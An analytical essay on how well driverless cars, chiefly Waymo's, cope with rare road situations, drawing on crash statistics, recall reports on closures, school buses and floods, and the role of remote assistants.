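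Showing that a car is safer than human drivers takes longer. Kalra and Paddock calculate that if the car's fatality rate is really 20% lower, 11 billion miles would give an 80% chance of demonstrating the difference with 95% confidence. If the rate is 5% lower, the figure is 215 billion miles. Less serious events need fewer miles because they are more common. Demonstrating a 20% improvement would take 161 million miles for reported injuries and 65 million for crashes.

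*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that estimates of billions of miles rely on the Gaussian distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. This objection has little effect on Kalra and Paddock's estimates. Their 275 million miles comes from the exact calculation above, and their 11 billion miles would include about 100 deaths, enough for the Gaussian to be a fair approximation. Their benchmark is a bigger problem, because it is the average for all American vehicles and roads, which is wrong for a robotaxi that drives only on certain streets. The human rate also changes over time, and was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994.

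A result of this kind shows how dangerous a car was on the roads it drove, but not whether it has 100 remaining weaknesses or 100,000. Some engineers hope to drive fewer test miles by cataloguing hazardous situations and checking the car against each. However, *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that if the distribution of hazards has a heavy tail, finding enough of the unknown ones may cost too much, even when the car does well on all the known ones.

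### The curse of rarity

Rare events are hard to find, and Liu and Feng argue that they are also hard to learn from when the data contain them. They call this the "curse of rarity".

Training a network means adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to raise its average score over the data. At each step the training software estimates the gradient, the change in each parameter that would raise the score fastest. It takes n samples, works out the adjustment X that each one favours, and averages them:

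estimate 1 = (X₁ + X₂ + … + Xₙ) / n.

The samples consist of normal events and rare, safety-critical ones, and ρ is the share of rare ones. Liu and Feng assume that the adjustments from normal events cancel out on average, so everything the network can learn about safety comes from the rare events. A second estimate therefore replaces X with zero for every normal event and still divides by n.

Their Theorem 1 shows that both estimates are right on average, and that the second never has a larger variance than the first, because it leaves out terms that contribute only noise. If the squared size of X is also independent of whether an event is rare, the variance of the first is at least 1/ρ times that of the second. This assumption means that normal events change the parameters about as much as rare ones do, but in directions that cancel.

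Liu and Feng suggest one in a million as a value for ρ. Suppose every rare event pushes a parameter up by 1, and every normal event pushes it up or down by 1 at random. The true gradient is then one millionth. To estimate it with a standard error of 10%, the second method needs 100 million samples, which contain about 100 rare events. The first method needs 100 trillion samples, a million times as many, because of the noise from normal events.

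This result depends heavily on the independence assumption. Liu and Feng defend it for networks with random starting values, particularly at the beginning of training, when a network is wrong about everything. Later, a network that drives well in normal traffic should receive only small corrections from normal events. If the normal events in the example push by 0.001 instead of 1, the first method needs only twice as much data as the second. So the factor of a million describes the start of training, or a badly designed training process, better than the fine-tuning of a competent driver. Training still needs those 100 rare events in either case.

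Liu and Feng propose three remedies. One is to train only on the rare events. This is difficult because the training data must also include near misses that ended well, so that the network can compare what failed with what worked, and because even a recording of a crash contains long stretches in which nothing dangerous has yet happened. Simulators that deliberately oversample dangerous traffic also address the shortage of dangerous events, like the one that O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) built for testing in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*. Another remedy is to make dangerous events less common, for instance with roadside sensors that detect traffic around corners. The third is to reason about rare events from normal ones, as people seem to do, but this contradicts the theorem's starting assumption.

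### If the model generalizes

An obvious objection to all these calculations is that a model that generalizes does not need to see each kind of situation. A driver who has never seen a sofa on the motorway can still steer round one. Novikov says explicitly that his model leaves out generalization and the transfer of skills. Hutter's learner is a lookup table of the kind Chollet described. Hutter calls it totally unrealistic as a model of deep learning, though he believes it captures at least one true reason why errors fall as they do.

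Generalization can help in two ways. First, a car may handle an unfamiliar situation safely at the first attempt, and Koopman's count excludes such situations because it covers only unsafe surprises. Second, fixing one kind of surprise may also fix related kinds. Koopman's second car faces 100,000 kinds. If each fix also covers 99 related kinds, there are in effect 1,000 groups, and a billion miles uncovers 63% of them. The distance between surprises then rises to 2.7 million miles, compared with 1.01 million if each fix covers only one kind. If each fix covers a thousand kinds, the second car has the same statistics as the first.

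Only experiments can show whether real networks generalize this widely, but some theory suggests what to expect. Hutter notes that his result would hold almost unchanged if a model sorted situations into fixed groups and treated all situations within a group alike. He finds it more plausible that the groups change as data accumulate, which would alter the law in ways he could not calculate. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) studies networks that learn artificial data built up by layers of rules, some common and some rare. These networks do more than memorize, but when they learn to classify the data, their error eventually falls with the same exponent as in the memorizing model, because they cannot deduce the rules behind rare features from the common ones. The error can take very long to reach that final rate of decline.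 When the task is instead to predict the next item in a sequence, the error also declines slowly, but for a different reason.

If driving resembles the classification task, a car can apply a rule it knows to any number of new scenes, but it has to encounter the rule first. A driver who knows that a worker's sign overrides the road markings can handle many layouts of cones, but no one could work out that rule from ordinary junctions. The relevant distribution would then be that of rules, which are surely fewer than scenes, but nobody knows whether it also has a heavy tail.

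It also helps if the car can detect that a situation is unfamiliar. Koopman observes that people often slow down when something on the road feels wrong, which gives them time to work out a response. He considers detecting the unfamiliar a weak point of machine learning, which tends to be overconfident about unfamiliar input. But at a = 1.25, a car that went from mishandling every new kind of situation to mishandling one in ten would gain as much as it would from driving 100,000 times as far.

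## Crash records of driverless fleets

Waymo's crash record is the strongest evidence that an automated driving system can cope with real roads over long distances. Waymo's latest figures cover 271.3 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas through June 2026. Compared with human drivers over the same distance in the same areas, its cars were in 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or a death. These counts include crashes regardless of fault, such as when another driver hits a robotaxi at a red light.

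The two percentages are based on very different numbers of crashes. The published rates imply about 183 Waymo injury crashes, compared with 1,024 expected of human drivers, and about three serious-injury crashes, compared with 58. If we treat the human rate as exact and the crashes as independent, the 95% confidence interval is 79% to 85% for the reduction in injury crashes and 85% to 99% for the reduction in serious-injury crashes. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain either reduction. It is harder to tell whether 1,024 and 58 are the right human benchmarks.

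### Building the human benchmark

Waymo gets data on its own crashes from the reports that companies must file with the federal road-safety regulator, and data on human drivers' crashes from police records. The company reports include much milder crashes. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions with vehicles or objects, the impact changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph, and few drivers would call the police about such a collision. Waymo therefore focuses on crashes with an injury or an airbag deployment, which both sources record fairly reliably.

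The regulator estimates that police records miss 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo divides the human injury rate by 0.68, which raises it by 47%. Waymo doesn't adjust the human rates for airbag crashes or serious injuries. Its rate of crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle is also 82% lower than the human rate, so the correction can't be the main source of Waymo's advantage.

The benchmark counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash in 200 miles, but each car has crashed once in 100. A fleet's record is like that of one of those cars, so comparing it with human crashes per mile makes the fleet look up to twice as bad as it is. The U.S. national rates for human drivers are 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles.

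Waymo leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because dense districts have more crashes. It doesn't adjust for time of day because the human mileage data are annual averages.

### Independent checks

In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, dealt with the reporting problem differently. They read the written account of each crash that companies reported for Level 4 cars between July 2021 and December 2024, and asked whether a reasonable person would have told the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 of the 736 crashes on public roads with the automation engaged, and 64 of those 159 involved driverless Waymo cars.

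Waymo's cars had driven about 50 million driverless miles by then, with 1.28 crashes per million miles compared with 4.06 for human drivers. That rate is 68% lower (confidence interval 60% to 75%). The rate of injury crashes was 81% lower (68% to 89%). The judgements are subjective, but the researchers counted every "maybe" against Waymo.

Their results differ most from Waymo's in San Francisco, where they found about 76% fewer injury crashes and Waymo reports 90% fewer. They found 35% fewer crashes of all kinds there. The table shows the human injury crash rates per million miles used for these results. Its last column applies Waymo's correction for unreported crashes to the IIHS rates.

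| City | Waymo's benchmark | Teoh and colleagues | Teoh and colleagues, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.95 | 1.33 | 1.96 |
| Los Angeles | 2.49 | 1.73 | 2.54 |
| Austin | 3.25 | 1.42 | 2.09 |
| San Francisco | 6.71 | 1.27 | 1.87 |

In Phoenix and Los Angeles the benchmarks nearly coincide after the correction, but in San Francisco Waymo's is still 3.6 times as high. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland, whereas Waymo gave more weight to the crowded districts that its cars serve, which probably represents the streets in question better. But San Francisco accounts for more than half of the 1,024 crashes expected of human drivers. If the corrected figure of 1.87 were right for that city, the overall reduction would still be about 71%, instead of 82%.

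Waymo's own researchers have published their method in a scientific journal. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) applies it to 56.7 million miles and eleven types of crash. An earlier study by the same group covered 7.1 million miles and found 80% fewer injury crashes, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026).

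Insurance claims provide a check that doesn't depend on police records. A peer-reviewed study led by the reinsurer Swiss Re, with Waymo's participation, found that Waymo's cars had 76% fewer property damage claims than human drivers over 3.8 million miles, and no injury claims. A second study, over 25 million miles, found 88% fewer property claims and 92% fewer injury claims. Compared with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, Waymo's cars had 86% fewer property claims and 90% fewer injury claims, so modern safety equipment explains little of the difference.

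### Where the reduction comes from

Almost half of the injury crashes that Waymo's cars avoided would have been between vehicles at junctions. Human drivers would have had 404 of these over the same distance, and Waymo's cars had 15. Waymo's cars also had two single-vehicle injury crashes, compared with an expected 72 for human drivers, and seven injury crashes with pedestrians, compared with an expected 93.

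Most of this improvement probably has little to do with unusual situations. Junctions are among the most familiar places on any route, and people often crash there because they are speeding, drunk or looking at a phone. Software that monitors every approach at once and keeps to the speed limit removes these causes without having to handle anything new. Teoh and colleagues point out that the human average includes impaired, distracted and aggressive drivers, so beating it doesn't show that a car drives as well as a person could.

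Rear-end crashes fell the least of the main types, from 169 to 88. In the IIHS data on two-vehicle crashes, driverless Waymo cars rear-ended another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did. Other drivers rear-ended the Waymo cars 40% less often, a difference that could be due to chance. A car has limited control over whether another driver hits it from behind, but sudden or unexplained braking makes such a crash more likely. The crash totals do not show how often the braking was necessary.

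### Other fleets

These results apply only to Waymo. Cruise ran driverless cars with similar sensors in the same city at the same time. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) found that Cruise's cars crashed significantly more often per mile than human drivers in San Francisco, while Waymo's crashed less often. The samples were small, at about 750,000 driverless miles for Cruise and a million for Waymo.

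No comparable rate exists for the other American fleets. US law requires companies to report crashes but not mileage, and only Waymo publishes its driverless miles, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Teoh and colleagues found ten Zoox crashes serious enough to report to the police, none of them in driverless operation, but without the mileage nobody can tell whether ten is high for the distance driven. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* instead compares the mix of crash types across all reporting companies, which doesn't require mileage, but a fleet could have a reassuring mix and still crash too often. The federal reports also cover only the United States, so they contain nothing about Baidu's robotaxis or the other fleets in China.

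Tesla's "zero notable incidents" in 380,000 unsupervised miles can't be used as a crash count, because the federal reports have no "notable" category. Even if it means that nobody was hurt, human drivers would have a 29% chance of matching that record, since they would average 1.2 injury crashes over the same distance at Waymo's benchmark rate for Austin.

Tesla's supervised cars have driven far more miles, but their crash rate would measure the software and the driver together. Even a high rate could reflect drivers who trust the software too much and stop watching the road, which IIHS identifies as a risk of such systems.

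### Disputes over the comparison

Critics object that Waymo chooses where its cars drive, and analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars travel only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance. In the IIHS data, 48% of Waymo's driverless crashes happened on roads with a limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. These are shares of crashes, not rates, but they suggest that the cars spend much more of their time on slow streets. Waymo's weighting by district addresses part of this objection, but it cannot correct for differences in which streets the cars and human drivers use within a district, and it doesn't show how the cars would perform outside the service area.

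Empty cars do lower the injury rate, as critics point out, because they have fewer people to injure. Of the 64 Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted, 31 involved an empty car, and 81% of those caused only property damage, compared with 55% when the car was occupied. But airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and the reduction in airbag crashes is just as large as the reduction in injuries.

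The MIT researcher Bryan Reimer told Sataua that Waymo's software and vehicles change constantly, so the older miles may come from a product that no longer exists. Waymo answers that pooling versions is normal in vehicle safety research and that splitting the data would weaken the statistics. Its successive updates are a better answer to Reimer's objection. Waymo reported 82% fewer injury crashes after 170 million miles, and the figure was the same after 220 million (Waymo, 2026) and 271 million. Since the average held while the distance grew by 60%, the newest 100 million miles must have had about the same reduction as the earlier ones. This doesn't rule out a bad software release, since a fault that lasted a few weeks would hardly change the total.

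There are still too few deaths to draw conclusions, as Waymo acknowledges. Kalra and Paddock based their figure of 275 million miles on the national death rate, but Teoh and colleagues provide a local one. At their rate of fatal crashes for human drivers in Waymo's cities, about six would be expected in 271 million miles. Waymo doesn't publish its fatal crashes separately, but includes them in the roughly three crashes it classes as "serious injury or worse". If all three were fatal, a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have three or fewer fatal crashes about 15% of the time. If none were fatal, the chance of such a fleet having no fatal crashes would be only 0.25%.

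Waymo also cites simulated reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The first result is unsurprising because the software doesn't drink or speed, so the second is more informative, since the software had to respond to someone else's mistake.

Reimer also objects that the cars are "highly automated" but not autonomous, because people behind the scenes help when the cars run into trouble. Waymo replies that its study compares crash rates, and that remote assistance has always been part of the design. This reply is good enough on safety, since it makes no difference to a pedestrian whether software or a remote employee kept the car from hitting them. But the crash record is weaker evidence of how well the software generalizes. A remote assistant can hardly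 help a car brake for a child who runs out, so the software must be responsible for most last-second escapes. But when the software has trouble with an odd situation, an assistant can guide the car out minutes before it becomes dangerous, and crash records don't show who prevented a crash.

### What a good average can hide

Suppose a car meets a situation it cannot handle once every 10,000 miles. Over Waymo's 271 million miles, that would be about 27,000 failures. In most of them the car would stop or creep past, and nobody would be hurt. If one failure in a thousand led to an injury, they would account for 27 of the 183 injury crashes, and fixing them all would improve the reduction in injury crashes from 82% to about 85%. A fleet could therefore fail in every rare situation it met and still have a far better record than human drivers, if its failures were usually harmless.

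Waymo's crash comparison leaves out many failures. It includes a crash in which another driver hits a stopped robotaxi, but not one in which that driver swerves around the robotaxi and hits a third car, because nothing touched the Waymo. It also leaves out cases where a robotaxi blocks a fire engine or makes an illegal turn, unless there is a collision.

The freeway ban of November 2026 shows how much the two kinds of evidence can differ. California's regulator called Waymo's freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety", while the company could accurately say that the incidents behind the ban caused no collisions or injuries. Even a freeway collision would not have changed the published crash reductions, because they cover only surface streets.

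Waymo argues that its low crash rate is proof that the cars can deal with the challenges a human driver meets in a lifetime. Its cars drive millions of miles a week, it says, so they regularly meet pedestrians who step out from behind parked cars and drivers who run red lights. That is right, and the safety result is impressive. But engineers have many examples of any event that the fleet meets regularly, however rarely a single driver sees it, so it isn't an edge case for the software. The record is good evidence of what Chollet calls local generalization, because no two of those pedestrians stepped out in the same way. It also extends to newer cities such as Atlanta, where the cars had 87% fewer injury crashes than the benchmark over their first 8.6 million miles. The crash rate gives almost no information about situations that the fleet has met only a handful of times, because even frequent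 failures there would barely change it.

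## Situations that driverless cars have handled badly

Most public evidence about situations that a driverless fleet rarely meets comes from individual failures. When a US company finds a safety defect in its vehicles, it must file a recall report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, describing the defect, how it was discovered and the remedy. For a robotaxi, the remedy is usually new software, which can reach the whole fleet within days or weeks. Outsiders can then see whether the same failure happens again.

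### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo began offering passengers freeway trips in California in November 2025. On 11 April 2026, one of its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into a freeway construction zone, and on 19 April the same thing happened five more times. Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that the roadworks were planned and that the cars did not recognize the signs. Waymo restricted its freeway driving until it had improved how the cars respond to closures.

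On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closure and into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo said the software had put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, had failed to recognize the construction zone, or both. It did not name the other hazards. Presumably, the software could steer a car into the empty lane behind the cones to avoid a hazard if it gave the cones too little weight.

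The incidents in these 13 entries happened on only three days. This is typical of a fleet in which every car runs the same software, because if one car handles a scene badly, the next one probably will too. What an engineer can learn from the 13 entries is therefore closer to what three separate cases would provide.

Waymo restricted freeway driving again, and on 8 June it decided to recall 3,871 cars. Between 16 and 29 June it updated their software. The update was meant to help the cars recognize construction zones better, prioritize those zones over other freeway hazards, and slow down when they might be inside one. Waymo also changed how it identifies planned roadworks and gave remote assistants more scope to help a car that had entered a construction zone. The company told NHTSA that it began to resume freeway operations on 25 June, but Sataua reports that freeway rides returned gradually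 from late July. Both may be right, since the cars can drive on freeways without passengers.

The fix did not prevent further closed-lane incidents. Waymo reported eight between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). On 5 November, three cars entered an active closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another car tried to overtake police who were deliberately holding back traffic.

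On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety". *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the DMV acted because the cars kept entering active construction zones despite earlier corrective measures. To have the ban lifted, Waymo must show that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

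Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides in every city, and on 19 November it filed a recall of its whole fleet of 4,488 cars over a problem with closed lanes. At the end of the month it was still working on the software and was keeping its cars off freeways as an interim remedy.

Waymo's cars entered closures 13 times in the 38 days up to 18 May and 11 times in the 40 days up to 9 November. How much the June software helped depends on how many closures the cars passed in each period. If they passed 1,000 in spring and 10,000 in autumn, the share they entered fell from 1.3% to 0.11%, but if they passed 1,000 in both periods, it fell only to 1.1%. Waymo also described the defect differently in the two recalls, so the counts may not cover quite the same events. The autumn entries do show that the cars still could not handle some closures with the June software.

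### Stopped school buses

In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, and stay stopped until the signals end. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after a news report about a Waymo in Atlanta. According to NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), the car came out of a side street to the right of a stopped bus, crossed in front of it near children getting off, turned left around it and drove past the extended stop arm.

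Waymo traced a series of such failures to the side effects of a software update. The company explains in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that its cars have features to keep them from getting in the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. These features caused no such trouble until a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicts what other road users intend to do. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus would sometimes calculate that it was holding up the bus or another priority vehicle, and would drive off to clear the way.

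The dangerous behaviour came from the combination of two parts of the system that were each reasonable on their own. A shortage of school buses in the training data does not explain it well, because the earlier software had not shown the behaviour and the new software was responding to the bus as a priority vehicle.

Waymo changed the software so that waiting for the bus takes priority over keeping out of its way. It installed the change between 5 and 17 November 2025 and formally recalled 3,067 cars in December. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions connected with the behaviour.

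Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a letter to Waymo from the school district's lawyers, has a longer list, with 19 violations between the start of the school year and 20 November, about 1.5 a week. Five occurred after Waymo wrote on 5 November that updates were in place. Some of these may have involved the old software, since the update did not reach every car until 17 November. In one of the five, a car drove past a school bus while a student who had just walked in front of the car was still in the road. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the streets when children travel to and from school.

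The district also tried to supply the examples that the cars seemed to lack, through a test day with two Waymo cars and seven buses, according to School Transportation News. Waymo told FOX 7 Austin, in *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*, that the joint exercise had gathered data on "various light patterns and conditions" and that its performance had materially improved. But the district reported further illegal passes in January 2026, including one on 14 January that involved a bus on a special-needs route.

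It isn't clear why the exercise failed. Recordings of flashing lights can help software judge whether a bus's signals are active, but they would do little to correct a planner that assigns the wrong priorities to driving rules. A staged session also probably lacks much of what complicates the real scene, such as impatient drivers and children running late.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a "recall query" covering 2,895 Waymo cars to assess whether a remedy was adequate. Most of the school-bus incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The first fix was therefore very likely incomplete, though NHTSA has not yet reached a finding, and the later incidents may have different causes from the original one. On 12 January, for instance, a car drove on because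 a remote assistant had wrongly told it that the bus's signals were off.

Waymo says it has had no school-bus citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Later changes may have worked, but the period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses are on the road.

### Floodwater

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The water was too deep to drive through. The software detected that the lane might be impassable, but it only slowed the car and kept going. Waymo recalled 3,791 cars in May. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), it said the cars tended to "slow but not stop" for water this deep on faster roads.

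Slowing down is a good response to most things a driver can't identify, and stopping on a fast road risks a crash from behind. Floodwater is an exception, because a car can lose control in it even at low speed. People misjudge floodwater, and it is also hard for driverless cars to judge because their cameras and lidar measure the surface of the water and not the road beneath it.

Waymo responded on the same day by using weather controls and map changes to keep its cars off faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. It was still developing a permanent remedy when it filed the recall. The interim measure shrinks the operational design domain but does not change how the software responds to floodwater. If no car drives into a flood under these restrictions, engineers will have evidence about the weather controls but will learn almost nothing about what the software would do if a car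 reached a flooded road.

### Police signals, emergencies and railway crossings

After a collision, Waymo filed another recall on the same day as its closed-lane recall, this time over intersections where a person directs traffic. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that a car was obeying an officer's directions when something temporarily blocked the officer from view. Rivers describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped for hand signals. The software probably stopped applying the instruction once the officer was out of sight. A human driver knows that an order to wait still applies while a lorry passes in front of the person who gave it. Waymo finished updating the fleet on 6 November, and a month is too short to tell whether the fix will hold.

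The car that tried to overtake the police had encountered what Californians call a traffic break. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions* that one or more patrol cars switch on their lights and weave slowly across all the lanes so that nobody can pass. This opens a gap in traffic for crews to clear debris or a wreck further on. The Waymo drove briefly onto the shoulder to get by before the police blocked it.

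Hogan had never heard of a traffic break when he first drove into one. He was confused, but he slowed down and stayed back because a police car was swerving with its lights on, and the officer plainly didn't want anyone to overtake. This is one driver's recollection, and drivers who got it wrong are less likely to write about it. Still, it is a good example of embodied generalization, because he worked out the rule from what the police seemed to be trying to do.

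At other emergency scenes, the problem is often that the car doesn't move. At a shooting in Austin in March 2026, a driverless car obstructed the emergency response until a police officer got in and drove it into a parking garage. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that the officer did this within 90 seconds of arriving. This solution relies on a trained person with time to spare, so it would not have helped much in the San Francisco power outage of December 2025, when many cars got stuck at once.

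The 2023 Cruise accident shows the opposite danger, because pulling over after a collision is normally the right response. Cruise recalled its cars to make them stay put after such a crash, but its driverless fleet was already off the road, so the new software was never tested in driverless service.

The best-known complaints about railway crossings concern Tesla's supervised software. In September 2025 NBC News reported on Tesla owners who had to brake because their cars did not stop for flashing crossing lights or a descending barrier. These were Level 2 cars, not driverless ones, and nobody outside Tesla knows how many crossings its cars handled properly.

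### What the cars lacked

The table sorts the better-documented cases by the ability that seems to have been missing.

| Case | What was missing | Basis | Did the fix hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix ramp closures | Recognition of a sign | Waymo's stated cause | No, cars entered other closures in May |
| Bay Area lane closures | Weighing of hazards, or the meaning of a line of cones | Waymo's stated causes | No, new entries from October |
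| School buses, autumn 2025 | Reading of intentions, then weighing of two duties | Waymo's stated cause | Probably not fully; most known incidents came later |
| Flooded road | Weighing of hazards | Inferred, since the car detected the water | Permanent fix still pending in May |
| Officer's hand signals | Reading of intentions while the officer is hidden | Inferred | Too early to tell |
| Police traffic break | Meaning of a combination, and reading of intentions | Inferred | No software fix yet; the cars are off freeways |

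In the school-bus and flood cases, the software detected what mattered but responded unwisely, so better cameras or more labelled pictures would have been of limited use. Only the Phoenix case comes close to the popular idea of an edge case as a strange object that the network has never seen, though a ramp closure sign is fairly ordinary.

The sorting is rough because the abilities depend on each other. A car may identify every cone correctly and still miss that together they close a lane, which engineers could call a failure of recognition or of understanding. Waymo also gives only a few sentences of explanation, without saying which of the faulty priorities engineers wrote by hand and which came from training. Too little training data may therefore have contributed to some of the weighing errors too.

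### Why a patch may not carry over

As part of the June remedy for construction zones, the software was to slow the car once it detected that it might be in one. This precaution could work only if the part of the remedy meant to detect the zones also worked. The Phoenix cars had failed to recognize the closures, and if the software failed to recognize another layout, the precaution would not take effect.

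The same remedy included a better response to emergency vehicles, again for when the car detects that it may be in a construction zone. Five months later, a Waymo tried to overtake the police on Highway 280. If the improvement was limited to construction zones, it could not have helped with a traffic break on an open freeway, even though police lights mean much the same to a person in both places.

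Errors in weighing one consideration against another are also hard to patch because many pairs of considerations can conflict, and the right order may change with the circumstances. Waymo corrected the school-bus behaviour by putting one duty above another, and the freeway behaviour by putting construction zones above other hazards. Ten such considerations can conflict in 45 pairs. A car should normally stay out of a coned-off lane, but perhaps not when a lorry is about to hit it from behind. A fixed ranking would get some of these exceptions wrong, and a ranking that engineers adjust after each incident may produce new errors elsewhere, just as a feature with a sensible purpose led to the school-bus failures.

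The same failure can also have several causes. Cars passed stopped buses in the autumn because of a misjudged priority, and on 12 January because a person gave a wrong answer. Engineers who remove one cause may discover another only when the failure continues.

All of this concerns systems in which engineers can find and change a priority. An end-to-end driving model may have no separate priority to find, which fits Koopman's conjecture that bad behaviour would be hard to train away. The parameters that produce the bad behaviour may also be used in many other situations, so retraining could either change too little or disrupt something that used to work. The Waymo cases can't confirm this, because the company's descriptions of features and priorities suggest that at least part of its software is modular, and the fixes fell short anyway. One could equally argue that a large network trained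 on varied examples would learn the general idea of a closed road and need fewer patches.

Hogan expects the companies to deal with such situations one at a time, "recall by recall". He lists some they may still have to deal with, such as a person without a uniform who waves the car through a red light, or an officer who sends it towards a freeway where it isn't allowed. Whether this approach succeeds depends on how many related situations each fix covers, as it did for Koopman's second car. The freeway case suggests that the number can be small, but it is only one case, and fixes that work don't prompt investigations.

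### Who records a failure

Austin's school buses account for so many of the cases partly because they carry cameras. The bus in the January incident had several on the outside to catch drivers who ignore the stop arm. Schools in Atlanta recorded six violations and Austin's recorded 19, but this doesn't show that the cars behaved better in Atlanta without figures for how many buses had cameras and how many Waymos were operating in each city. The traffic break became widely known because another motorist filmed it. Waymo's own monitoring detected the first known case of the school-bus fault, on 22 September 2025, and nobody had issued a citation for it.

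Waymo appears in most of these cases largely because its American fleet is large. The scarcity of comparable cases from Zoox, Tesla's small driverless fleet or the Chinese operators does not mean that their software copes better.

Almost no one counts how often driverless cars handle these situations correctly. In December 2025 NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each of its cars had encountered a stopped school bus. Dividing the number of violations by the number of encounters would give a failure rate, and comparing the rates before and after the fix would show how much it helped.

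A fair comparison with human drivers would need data on their errors at the same buses and the same roadworks. Such data exist for one bus on one morning. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the federal accident investigators, reconstructs the 12 January event from video. Six vehicles passed the bus while it was stopped. Five were ordinary passenger vehicles, and the sixth was the Waymo, which had been the first to stop. Before deciding on the school-bus recall, Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers pass buses illegally, but the company left the figures out of its recall report.

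Such figures would help settle whether the cars are more dangerous around school buses than human drivers are. They would be less useful for judging generalization, because people and software probably fail for different reasons. A person who drives past a stop arm most likely hasn't noticed it or is in a hurry, and would rarely think the bus driver wanted them to get out of the way.

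## How remote staff help driverless cars

A driverless car that gets through a confusing scene may have had help from a person in another state or country. All the large American operators employ such people. Aurora (2026), the driverless trucking company, compares them to the dispatchers who advise human truck drivers. Judging how much of a successful trip was due to the software requires knowing how often the cars depend on remote staff, and for what.

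### One request from start to finish

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a car that comes to roadworks where the cones stand in an unusual pattern and can't determine which lane they close. The car sends that question to a remote assistant. Waymo routes each request to an available agent it has certified for that type of question.

The agent sees live video from the car's outside cameras and a 3D picture of what the software has detected. The agent can also rewind the video to check how the scene developed. For the cones, the agent only has to indicate which lane is closed. In harder scenes, the agent can tell the car to use a particular lane or propose a path for it.

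After a driverless car asks a remote agent for help, its software keeps control of the car and continues to use its own sensor data. In a letter to Edward Markey, a US senator who was investigating remote assistance, Waymo said its software resolves the vast majority of these requests before an agent answers. When advice arrives, the software checks it against current sensor data. In one case Waymo describes, a car delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to ride into that route. Once the road was clear, the car backed up, the agent proposed a path back into the lane, and the car took it. If the software finds no safe way forward, the car stays where it is until the scene changes or a roadside crew collects it.

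How much the remote agent contributes varies a great deal, so a simple count of requests doesn't measure it. In the cone example, the software had already detected the important objects and reduced the problem to one question. In another of Waymo's examples, a truck has to get past on a narrow, blocked street. Waymo's cars normally keep off private driveways, but the agent guides the car into one to make room. The agent has to recognize that the situation justifies an exception, which is much of what makes edge cases hard.

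### When a distant person drives

In teleoperation, a distant person steers, brakes or accelerates the car directly. Connection delays matter much more here than when staff only give advice, because advice that a lane is closed, for example, is normally still correct a second later. With a one-way delay of 300 milliseconds, a car at 30 mph moves about 4 metres before the operator sees each image, and it moves further while the operator's command travels back.

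Tesla lets remote operators drive its cars as a last resort. They may take over only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph, for instance to get it out of a dangerous position without waiting for a crew. The newsletter Changing Lanes reports that Baidu and WeRide also use remote driving in China.

Waymo says it has never used remote driving, but it has built a tool that comes close to it. If a car has stopped in a lane of a fast road, a specially trained agent can prompt it to move onto the shoulder at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles. As of February 2026, Waymo had used the tool only in training.

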